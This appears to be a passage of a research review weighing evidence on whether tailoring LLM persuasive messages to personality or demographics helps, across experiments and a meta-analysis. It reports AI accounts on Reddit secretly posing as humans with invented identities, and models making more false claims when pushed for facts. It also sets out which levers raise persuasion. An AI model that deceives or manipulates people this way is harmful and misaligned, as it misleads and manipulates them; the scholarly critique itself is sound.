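Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, studied how models word persuasive messages. They asked 19 models to change someone's mind about the death penalty, abortion and three other disputed issues, and varied that person's personality in the prompt. The models completed 9,171 of 11,400 requests. Software then counted words in categories that earlier research had linked to persuading people with each trait.

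When writing for someone high rather than low in neuroticism, nine models used more anxiety words, such as "worry" and "fear", by an average of about four per thousand words. For someone high in conscientiousness, five models used more achievement words, such as "work" and "win", also by an average of about four per thousand. The other models showed no significant change in these words. Two models used fewer words about thinking for people high in openness, the opposite of what the researchers expected. There was no notable change for extraversion or agreeableness, and no model made more than seven of the 15 adjustments the researchers looked for.

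The neuroticism result may help explain why the phone ads for that trait failed. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people avoid ads that remind them of their worries without offering safety. If a model adds fear when prompted with the word "neuroticism", its message can describe the trait accurately and still put the reader off. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues did not use human readers, so this connection still needs to be tested.

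The results for extraversion show the limits of counting words. Matching messages to extraversion had one of the most reliable effects in the iPhone experiments, yet the 19 models did not noticeably change their social vocabulary for extraverts. An ad can change what readers imagine doing with a phone by describing it at a party, but an argument about the death penalty has much less room for this kind of tailoring.

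Matz and colleagues also suggest that openness and extraversion did well because they are the easiest traits to observe in other people, so the text that models learn from may contain more examples of them. In a related study, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to adopt a personality themselves. The models expressed openness and neuroticism clearly when asked to, but conscientiousness and agreeableness less clearly.

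Matz and colleagues suggest that tailoring to agreeableness failed because agreeable people are easier to persuade with any message. This doesn't fully explain the result, because someone who likes both ads can still prefer one of them. A more convincing explanation, which they also suggest, is that agreeable people value kindness and harmony, which none of the ads mentioned. The prompts for the opposite type may also have mattered. The researchers had replaced the questionnaire's word "quarrelsome" with the more flattering "competitive", and an ad for competitive people doesn't necessarily put off agreeable ones.

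The donation appeals in China support the explanation based on kindness, because agreeableness did predict which version people preferred on at least one of the three measures. A request to help disaster victims gives an agreeable person something to care about, which a phone's camera probably doesn't.

### Profiles with all five traits

When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it dealt with each in a separate sentence. This may limit any advantage of using a full profile, even though it describes a person more completely than a single trait does.

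This is what one would expect if the model turns each adjective into its usual phrases. Three adjectives produce three sets of phrases, which a short ad has to place side by side. To combine them, the model would have to infer what a mixture of traits implies, perhaps that a curious introvert would enjoy a small museum early in the morning. The prompt didn't include an example of such a combination or tell the model to plan before writing. Xu and colleagues also targeted only one trait at a time, and they suggest that future prompts should have the model plan its argument first. In May 2026, Kellogg Insight reported that most research still targeted a single trait.

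In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) did use full profiles in an experiment with a later model, GPT-4o. They asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and describe each in detail, including their mood, the weather and what they were doing. For each moment, GPT-4o decided whether a message encouraging exercise would have been welcome, and wrote one if so. It did this in eight ways, using four methods of prompting or training, each with and without the person's Big Five scores. Participants rated 2,345 messages.

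Giving the model a person's personality scores did not detectably improve its messages on any of the measures. The more elaborate methods, one of which trained the model on feedback from 210 other people with known personalities, had no consistent advantage either. The comparison was demanding because the messages written without personality scores already drew on a detailed account of the person's situation. A conscientiousness score may add little to the information that someone is tired and at home on a rainy day.

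Hofer and colleagues found that people who received a higher share of personality-informed messages rated their messages as more personal and appropriate overall. They suggest that rapport may build up over many messages. But GPT-4o's decisions about when to write determined each person's share, so people with higher shares may have differed from the others to begin with. Participants also rated messages they might have received in the past, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone exercised more.

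Other researchers have given the chatbot itself a full personality profile. In the last experiment of *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4.1 imitated each participant's Big Five profile in one conversation and its opposite in another, to test which chatbot the person felt closer to. Feeling closer to a chatbot does not necessarily mean being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots with different personalities asked people for charitable donations. The personalities changed how much people trusted the chatbots and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change whether they donated.

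## Does a tailored message beat a good untailored one?

When a language model writes a single persuasive text, tailoring it to the reader usually brings no measurable gain over a good generic text. In the largest experiment, GPT-4's generic political messages moved opinion by 6.2 points and its tailored ones by 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes moved it by only 3.1 points. Two experiments on donation appeals had conflicting results on whether tailoring helps. Almost all of this research used messages tailored to facts such as age, sex and party, so it tests microtargeting more directly than psychographic targeting.

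### A new message for each reader

Hackenburg and Margetts ran the largest experiment, with 8,587 American adults and messages that GPT-4 wrote in July 2023. Participants first reported their age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. The researchers' website inserted some of these answers into a prompt as attributes of "Person X", and GPT-4 immediately wrote an argument of around 200 words to persuade this person to accept a given position. For every message, the researchers also instructed the model to fit its arguments, tone and style to the person, to avoid mentioning the personal details, and to pass as human.

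The researchers randomly assigned 64% of participants to read a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. Another 10% read a message tailored to attributes they did not have, 16% read a generic message that GPT-4 wrote with no information about the reader, and 10% read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the position. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support, compared with reading nothing.

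| Issue | Accurately tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy (against stronger rights) | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Generic messages did significantly better than accurately tailored ones on China and NATO. Tailored messages did better on privacy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hardly any message changed opinions on renewable energy, probably because support was already very high.

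Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic text the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote a new one for each reader in the generic-message group, and nobody chose the best of several. This made the generic text easier to beat than a message chosen by pretesting would have been.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

How well tailoring appears to work in these results depends on the comparison. Accurately tailored messages clearly persuaded people compared with no message, by 4.83 points. They moved people 1.71 points more than wrongly tailored messages did, which makes their effect more than 50% larger, but a gap at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive (p = 0.152). They did 1.37 points worse than generic messages (p = 0.226).

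That last p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points. Tailoring may therefore have reduced persuasion by a few points or made no difference, but a gain of more than a point looks unlikely. In the pooled results, the only significant difference between any two kinds of message was that generic messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 3.08 points (p = 0.016).

In the clearest case, messages about NATO, accurate tailoring was almost six times as persuasive as wrong tailoring (p < 0.001), but a generic message was more persuasive than either. Most of the experiments on personality-matched ads could not have detected this because they had no group that saw a generic message.

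Giving GPT-4 more information did not help either. Each additional attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No single attribute, including party, worked better than the others. The researchers found no differences in response to tailoring by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, but people aged 46 or over were more persuaded by tailored messages than younger people were. Because this was one of six such comparisons, the age difference could be due to chance and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

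Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone, so tailoring them would add little. GPT-4 may also misjudge what particular groups believe, or treat every Democrat as the average Democrat and write something that sounds like a stereotype.

### The dispute with Teeny and Matz

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had worked together on the iPhone and Rome experiments, criticised the study in a letter to the journal. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) respond to two objections: that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages, and that the researchers had used "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics", so a null result was "expected".

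The two sides agree on the first objection, that the tailoring was weak. Readers of accurately tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would suit someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But weak tailoring can't be the whole explanation. Wrongly tailored messages were only half as persuasive as generic ones, so the attributes must have changed the text enough to affect how persuasive it was. A campaign that used the same model with a similar prompt would also have got the same weak tailoring.

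On the second objection, Hackenburg and Margetts reply that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns hold this information. Teeny and Matz are right that the experiment provides little evidence about the Big Five, because GPT-4 never received a personality score. Their claim that the result was to be expected is less convincing. One of the ten attributes was political ideology, which Matz and colleagues had themselves used to match climate speeches to readers. A campaign can also look up a voter's age and often their party, but it would have to infer most psychological traits and would get some of them wrong.

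The strongest point in the reply is that the studies measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts compared people's opinions with those of a control group, while most studies of trait-matched ads asked people to rate the ads. Few researchers have therefore checked whether matching a message to personality changes attitudes, and it may still do so.

Hackenburg and Margetts also say they never claimed that AI could not personalise effectively. In their original paper, they suggested the result might be a lower bound, since later models could tailor better. But later models may also write better generic messages, so the gap between tailored and generic messages could stay the same.

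Teeny and Matz's 2026 review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, helps sort out such disagreements by classifying studies according to the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the tailoring, and the way the message reaches people. Hackenburg and Margetts's results and those of the iPhone experiments can both be right, because Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailoring to self-reported demographics and politics, with up to nine attributes at once, while the iPhone experiments tested tailoring to one self-reported personality trait at a time.

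The review is less useful for judging the size of the benefit because it is a scoping review, which maps a field without necessarily pooling its results. A Kellogg Insight article is too generous when it says the common theme of the research is that individualised messages perform better than generic ones. Many studies never included a generic message, and the results of the larger ones that did are weaker than this summary suggests. The article also warns that tailoring could backfire if people find it invasive.

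### Different wording, much the same argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with a different design. They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against whatever view each participant already held. Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to their demographic and political answers. (Two further groups chatted with the model.)

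Tailored and generic messages moved attitudes by similar amounts, about 2.5 to 4 percentage points for the effective treatments, although the researchers had predicted that tailored messages would do better. Their effects on people's willingness to vote for a candidate who agreed with the message were also similar.

The experiments were large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 2 points, but not a gap of 1 point. If a generic message moves opinion by 3 points, an extra point from tailoring would make it a third more persuasive, and many campaigns would pay for that. Argyle and colleagues rule out the large benefit that theories of persuasion usually predict, but they could have missed a modest one.

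The researchers also checked how tailoring had changed the text. They used software to convert each message into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the results. Generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, so GPT-4 had clearly written them differently. But when GPT-4o summarised each message's main argument in one sentence, the clusters for the summaries largely overlapped. This made the experiment a clean test of tailoring, because neither group got better arguments. It may also explain the result, if readers cared more about the argument than about how GPT-4 had tailored the wording to them.

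Argyle and colleagues tested only one set of demographic and political facts, and they accept that information that is harder to obtain might make tailoring work.

### Writing as a member of the reader's party

A model can also tailor a message by sounding like someone from the reader's own side. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) with 4,955 Americans, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages in the language of one party, without naming the party, and others without being given a role. Professional political consultants wrote a third set.

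Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.23 points more persuasive than plain GPT-4 messages when they argued for a position, and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against one. Neither difference was significant, and they roughly cancel out.

The comparison mattered here too. Messages against vaccine mandates written in the voice of the reader's own party beat those in the voice of the other party by 3.69 points, a highly significant difference, but they had no advantage over plain messages. Role-play did best with the message that elections are rigged, where the version in the voice of the reader's own party beat the plain version by 2.55 points, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

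The role-play may have been too subtle, since participants identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Plain GPT-4 messages beat the consultants' by 3.01 points when arguing for a position and by 2.35 points when arguing against one. On these figures, a campaign would have gained more by replacing its consultants' messages with plain GPT-4 messages than by having GPT-4 imitate a party.

### Charity appeals and the cost of a wrong profile

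The most favourable evidence for tailoring comes from *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), which measured donations. The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short social media posts for six real cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a post tailored to the participant, a generic post and a post tailored to somebody else.

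Tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones in the first experiment, with 658 people, but they raised more in the second, with 642. The table shows results from the second experiment.

| Outcome | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus donated per post, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7), model's posts | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
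| Persuasiveness (1 to 7), human-written posts | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The gain in donations was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent per post. Every participant had a fixed budget and saw all six posts on one page, so giving more to one charity left less for the others. The experiment therefore shows which posts attracted a larger share, but not that tailoring would raise a charity's total income.

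Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked the second time because the human writers were better matched to their readers. In the first experiment, students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote for all 24 groups. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. This is plausible, but it would explain only a gain from human tailoring, because the researchers reused the model's posts from the first experiment. Readers also rated the model's tailored and generic posts almost identically. The donation figures don't show whether the gain came from human tailoring alone, because the researchers found no significant difference between human and model posts in how much tailoring helped.

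Wrong tailoring did more consistent harm, at least when the model wrote the posts. In both experiments, people rated the model's wrongly tailored posts below its generic ones, and in the first experiment wrong tailoring also reduced donations. Ratings of human-written posts did not drop in this way. Perhaps the model's posts reflected the profile more strongly, which would make a mistake more obvious.

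Errors like these could cancel any benefit. Suppose a charity used the model's tailored posts and had the right profile for six people in ten, roughly the accuracy possible with personality scores inferred from Facebook posts. The average rating would be 0.6 × 4.93 + 0.4 × 4.55, or 4.78, below the 4.94 for sending everyone the generic post. Real mistakes would usually be milder. In the experiment, an older, religious, right-wing man got posts written for young, non-religious, left-wing women, whereas a campaign might get only one attribute wrong. Still, Caffier and colleagues' advice to use generic messages when the data is unreliable seems sound.

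### What the meta-analysis covers

The main meta-analysis on model persuasion, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), compares models with human persuaders, so it doesn't test whether tailored messages beat untailored ones. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Models have since improved, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones beat expert humans in conversation, apparently by supplying more information faster.

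Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, involved personalisation. It contributed one tailored estimate, from 300 people, out of 12 estimates in total. Because it tested live debates, the meta-analysis includes no tailored written messages, and its average is not evidence for or against tailoring.

The number is small partly because Hölbling and colleagues included only studies that directly compared a model with a human, which excludes experiments like Hackenburg and Margetts's, where GPT-4 wrote all the messages. But they also list personalisation among the main gaps in the research, because most of the studies they reviewed gave everyone the same kind of message.

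### Secret replies on Reddit

In the best-known test outside a survey, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to reply to people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. The test ran from November 2024 to March 2025 without the participants' knowledge. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta", which is a stricter measure than a persuasiveness rating.

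The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as inferred by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier delta-winning comments imitated the community's style. In each condition, the system drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it.

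| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalised replies won deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. If the conditions were about equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and the personalised replies won roughly two more deltas than the generic ones. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so personalisation could have made the replies noticeably more or less persuasive. Reliably detecting a true advantage of 1.2 points would take around 16,000 posts per condition. The abstract also doesn't report any check of whether the guesses about people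 were correct.

The gap between AI and human replies is far too large to be chance, but the comparison is uneven. The human baseline covers direct replies from all kinds of users, including careless ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The AI could also invent a relevant life story for each argument, which an honest human can't do. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. But the generic replies did better than 96% of the forum's most successful human persuaders, so carelessness among ordinary users doesn't explain the whole gap.

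The experiment drew severe criticism because the forum banned undisclosed AI and its members had not agreed to take part. Its moderators called the project "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers answered that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks. That defence is especially weak for the personalised condition, because a model guessed people's ethnicity and politics from their posting histories for a test too small to show whether personalisation helped.

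The university stood by its approval but gave the lead investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the university's ethics committee had told the researchers the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers decided not to publish the study, so the results appear only in an extended abstract they wrote while the experiment was still running.

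## Does a profile help more in conversation?

Chatbots persuade people more in conversation than with a single message, but giving them information about the person beforehand adds little. In the largest set of experiments, personal information raised a model's effect by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, from 8.5 points without it. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points. An earlier debate experiment found a larger benefit from a profile, although the 81% figure researchers often quote from it compares GPT-4 with human opponents and so doesn't isolate that benefit. Few experiments have given a chatbot the Big Five scores of the person it was trying to persuade, and the clearest example had only 33 participants.

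### What people reveal as they talk

The writer of a single message knows only what is in the profile, but a chatbot also reads each reply. Suppose a city wants residents to support a new tram line, and one of them runs a café on the route. Her profile lists her age, her party and a high score for conscientiousness, so a tailored leaflet might praise the trams' punctuality. In a chat, she says that the building work will close her street for a year. The chatbot can then talk about compensation for small businesses, which the leaflet's writer would not have known to mention from her personality score.

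A chatbot can respond to her remark about trams without guessing at her personality, whereas a campaign usually has to infer trait scores, with large errors. The remark is also more relevant than her conscientiousness, which is only loosely connected to trams. A stored profile may therefore add less to a conversation than to a leaflet. But it could also add more, because a chatbot has several chances to use the profile and can drop an appeal that isn't working.

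A chatbot without a profile still adapts to what the person writes, so comparing chatbots with and without a profile measures only the added effect of having information about the person in advance.

### Where the 81% figure comes from

In the debate experiment for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had each of 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned topics and sides at random, so people often had to defend a view they did not hold. Each debate had a four-minute opening, a three-minute rebuttal and a three-minute conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

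In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, but no personality traits. GPT-4 was instructed to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

The table shows how each condition changed the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent. The last row is calculated from the published results.

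| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile, against a human without one | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without a profile, against a human without one | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with a profile, against a human without one | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 with a profile, against GPT-4 without one | about +49% | about +2% to +117% |

The 81% figure combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the profile. Only the last row shows the effect of the profile alone. Salvi and colleagues give a p-value of 0.04 for that effect, and dividing the two odds ratios (1.81 by 1.22) gives its approximate size. The profile probably helped GPT-4, but the experiment can't show whether it helped a little or a lot.

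Later papers often attribute the whole 81% to personalisation. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) says that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) mentions the human comparison in its literature review, but in its sample size calculation it uses the figure as an 81.2% increase in "the probability of persuasion with personalization" and converts it to a Cohen's d of 0.33. The comparison with plain GPT-4 would give a d of about 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect.

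The 81% is also a rise in odds, not probability, so it would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. The same calculation gives another popular figure from the experiment, that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. That figure excludes ties, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents.

On average, people who debated GPT-4 when it had their profile moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent's side, on the five-point scale, than people who debated a human who didn't have it. In the other three conditions, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Some of the profile's benefit may therefore have come from keeping people from persuading themselves of the position they were assigned.

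It is unclear how GPT-4 used the profile. Its writing style was much the same with and without one, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different issues to raise. This choice may have mattered more than usual in these debates, for two reasons. The prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, so it could not try many arguments. Participants were also often defending a position they did not hold, so what they wrote was a poor guide to their real opinions, and their party affiliation may have been a better one. In an ordinary chat, a model can write more and people usually say what they think, so the same profile might add less.

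### A much larger test

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested personalisation on a far larger scale. In three studies, British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations ran for two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured people's opinions on a 0 to 100 scale before and after, and compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In total, 42,357 people took part, and the usual figure of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once.

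The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to put the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it in the model's prompt. The second was to train models further on thousands of earlier conversations that had been especially persuasive, about half of which came with personal data. This data included the person's opinion and reasons, plus nine other items such as age, gender, education, ideology, party and trust in AI.

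The third method used a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which reply would persuade someone most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. In a random half of conversations, the reward model had access to the same personal data.

Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. The gain was similar for each method and never exceeded 1 point. There were enough conversations to establish that personalisation helps, but only slightly. The data did not include Big Five scores.

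In the simplest method, the model received people's reasons in their own words, which should be more useful for arguing about a policy than a trait score. This may have added so little because people gave the same reasons during the conversation anyway, or because the best arguments work on most people, whatever their reasons. The estimate covers only conversations, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

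The debate experiment and the *Science* studies do not necessarily conflict. The profile's benefit in the debates was about 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.01 to more than 0.4. Assuming that opinions in the British studies had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points would be about 0.02 standard deviations, just inside that interval. The debate experiment had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, and a small experiment that barely reaches statistical significance tends to overestimate an effect. But a profile may also have been more useful in those short debates.

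The table compares personal information with other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The starting points differ because each comparison used different models or conditions.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Adding a reward model to open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
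| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Using ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Having GPT-4o hold a conversation instead of writing one 200-word message | 2.94 | 6.1 |

With commercial models, the reward model increased persuasion only slightly more than personal information did. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personal information, and a campaign can do this without collecting any data. The 8.3 points in that row came from a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

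Two prompts that relied on psychology were significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt. One told the model to use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the audience's moral values. The other used deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out a person's views and listening to them. The moral reframing prompt was the closest of the eight to psychographic targeting, but the models had no measurement of anyone's values and may have guessed them badly.

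### Why supplying more facts persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their experimental conditions.

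This is strong evidence but not proof that the claims persuaded people. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and prompting for evidence may also change a message's length or tone.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may move a person slightly, people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or more claims may give a better chance of including the one that matters to a particular person. The data can't show which explanation is correct, but if the third is, giving more information partly replaces having a profile, because a chatbot that makes 25 claims has less need to predict which one will work.

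Models were less accurate when prompted to rely on facts. In the *Science* studies, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training methods. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

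The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of asking a model for as many facts as possible. This suggests that a model could become more accurate without becoming much less persuasive.

### Beating experts without a personality profile

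The 2026 study of expert persuaders shows how persuasive a model can be by supplying information. The researchers paired 6,923 people with either an AI or a human for text conversations, without telling them which. For the political conversations, they told models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to use information to make their case. The paper does not mention giving the models a personality profile. The next table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

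| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second study, 43 of them trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

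The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much.

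These results suggest that psychological tailoring may help less than one might expect. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The researchers also tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener, some of them psychological, changed the AI's lead over humans. Only the listener's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly did. However, this test compared AI with humans, not one argument with another, so different people may still respond best to different arguments.

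People could not reliably tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In a final experiment, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The prompt told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice rather than simply supply as many facts as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this approach because conversations packed with information had been less effective at getting people to take political action in earlier work. The link between facts and persuasion may therefore hold better for opinions than for behaviour.

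### When "personalised" means only a conversation

Some experiments that seem to support personalisation lacked an unpersonalised persuasive conversation for comparison. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate as highly effective. A personalised conversation with a model increased donations to the foundation by 46.6%, compared with 28.7% for a fixed message written by a model.

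The conversation clearly did better than the message, but it was also both interactive and personalised, while the message was neither. In the *Science* studies, conversation was considerably more persuasive than a fixed message, while personal information added less than a point. The same may be true of donations, but testing this would require a fourth group that had a persuasive conversation without personalisation. The only other group in this experiment had a control conversation.

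The word "personalised" also has different meanings in this research. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a "personalized" conversation is one in which the participant chose the topic. These conversations changed opinions more than a control conversation did, but this result does not show whether a profile makes a conversation more persuasive.

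*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation on everyday tasks. The researchers varied how warm the assistant was and how far it adapted its advice to the user's context, and they included an untailored version. People were more likely to follow the assistant than the expert even when the assistant's advice was not personalised. Some of the variations changed how persuasive the assistant was, but they had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it in their decisions.

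### Chatbots that know a person's Big Five scores

Few researchers have tested what a Big Five profile adds to a persuasive conversation. Timm and colleagues included such a profile in their study. They asked 33 people for their age, gender, profession, education and country, and measured their personality with a ten-question test. Each participant then had four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and read two fixed arguments. In the debates, participants defended the side they favoured, or a randomly assigned one if they were neutral. The topics, such as whether space tourism should be limited until there are better safety rules, were not strongly partisan.

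In one version of the debate, the model's prompt contained the person's demographics and personality scores. In another, the model could invent statistics and sources. The most elaborate version combined both methods, using three copies of the model that exchanged messages the person couldn't see. For each reply, one copy suggested how to appeal to the person, another supplied statistics, and the third wrote the reply.

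| Type of debate | People who moved towards the model's view | Average shift on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Invented statistics allowed | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Personalised | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Personalised, with invented statistics | 51.0% | 1.15 |

The margins of error are about 17 percentage points and 0.46 scale points either way, so the ranking could easily change in a larger experiment. The model also received demographics and personality together, so it is impossible to tell what the Big Five scores contributed. The results don't support the idea that simply adding a personality profile to the prompt helps, but they also don't show that profiles are useless in conversation.

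The personalised debates may have gone badly because replies were limited to about 200 words and attention to personality left less space for facts. Timm and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the model used much of each reply to sympathise with the person and restate their opinion.

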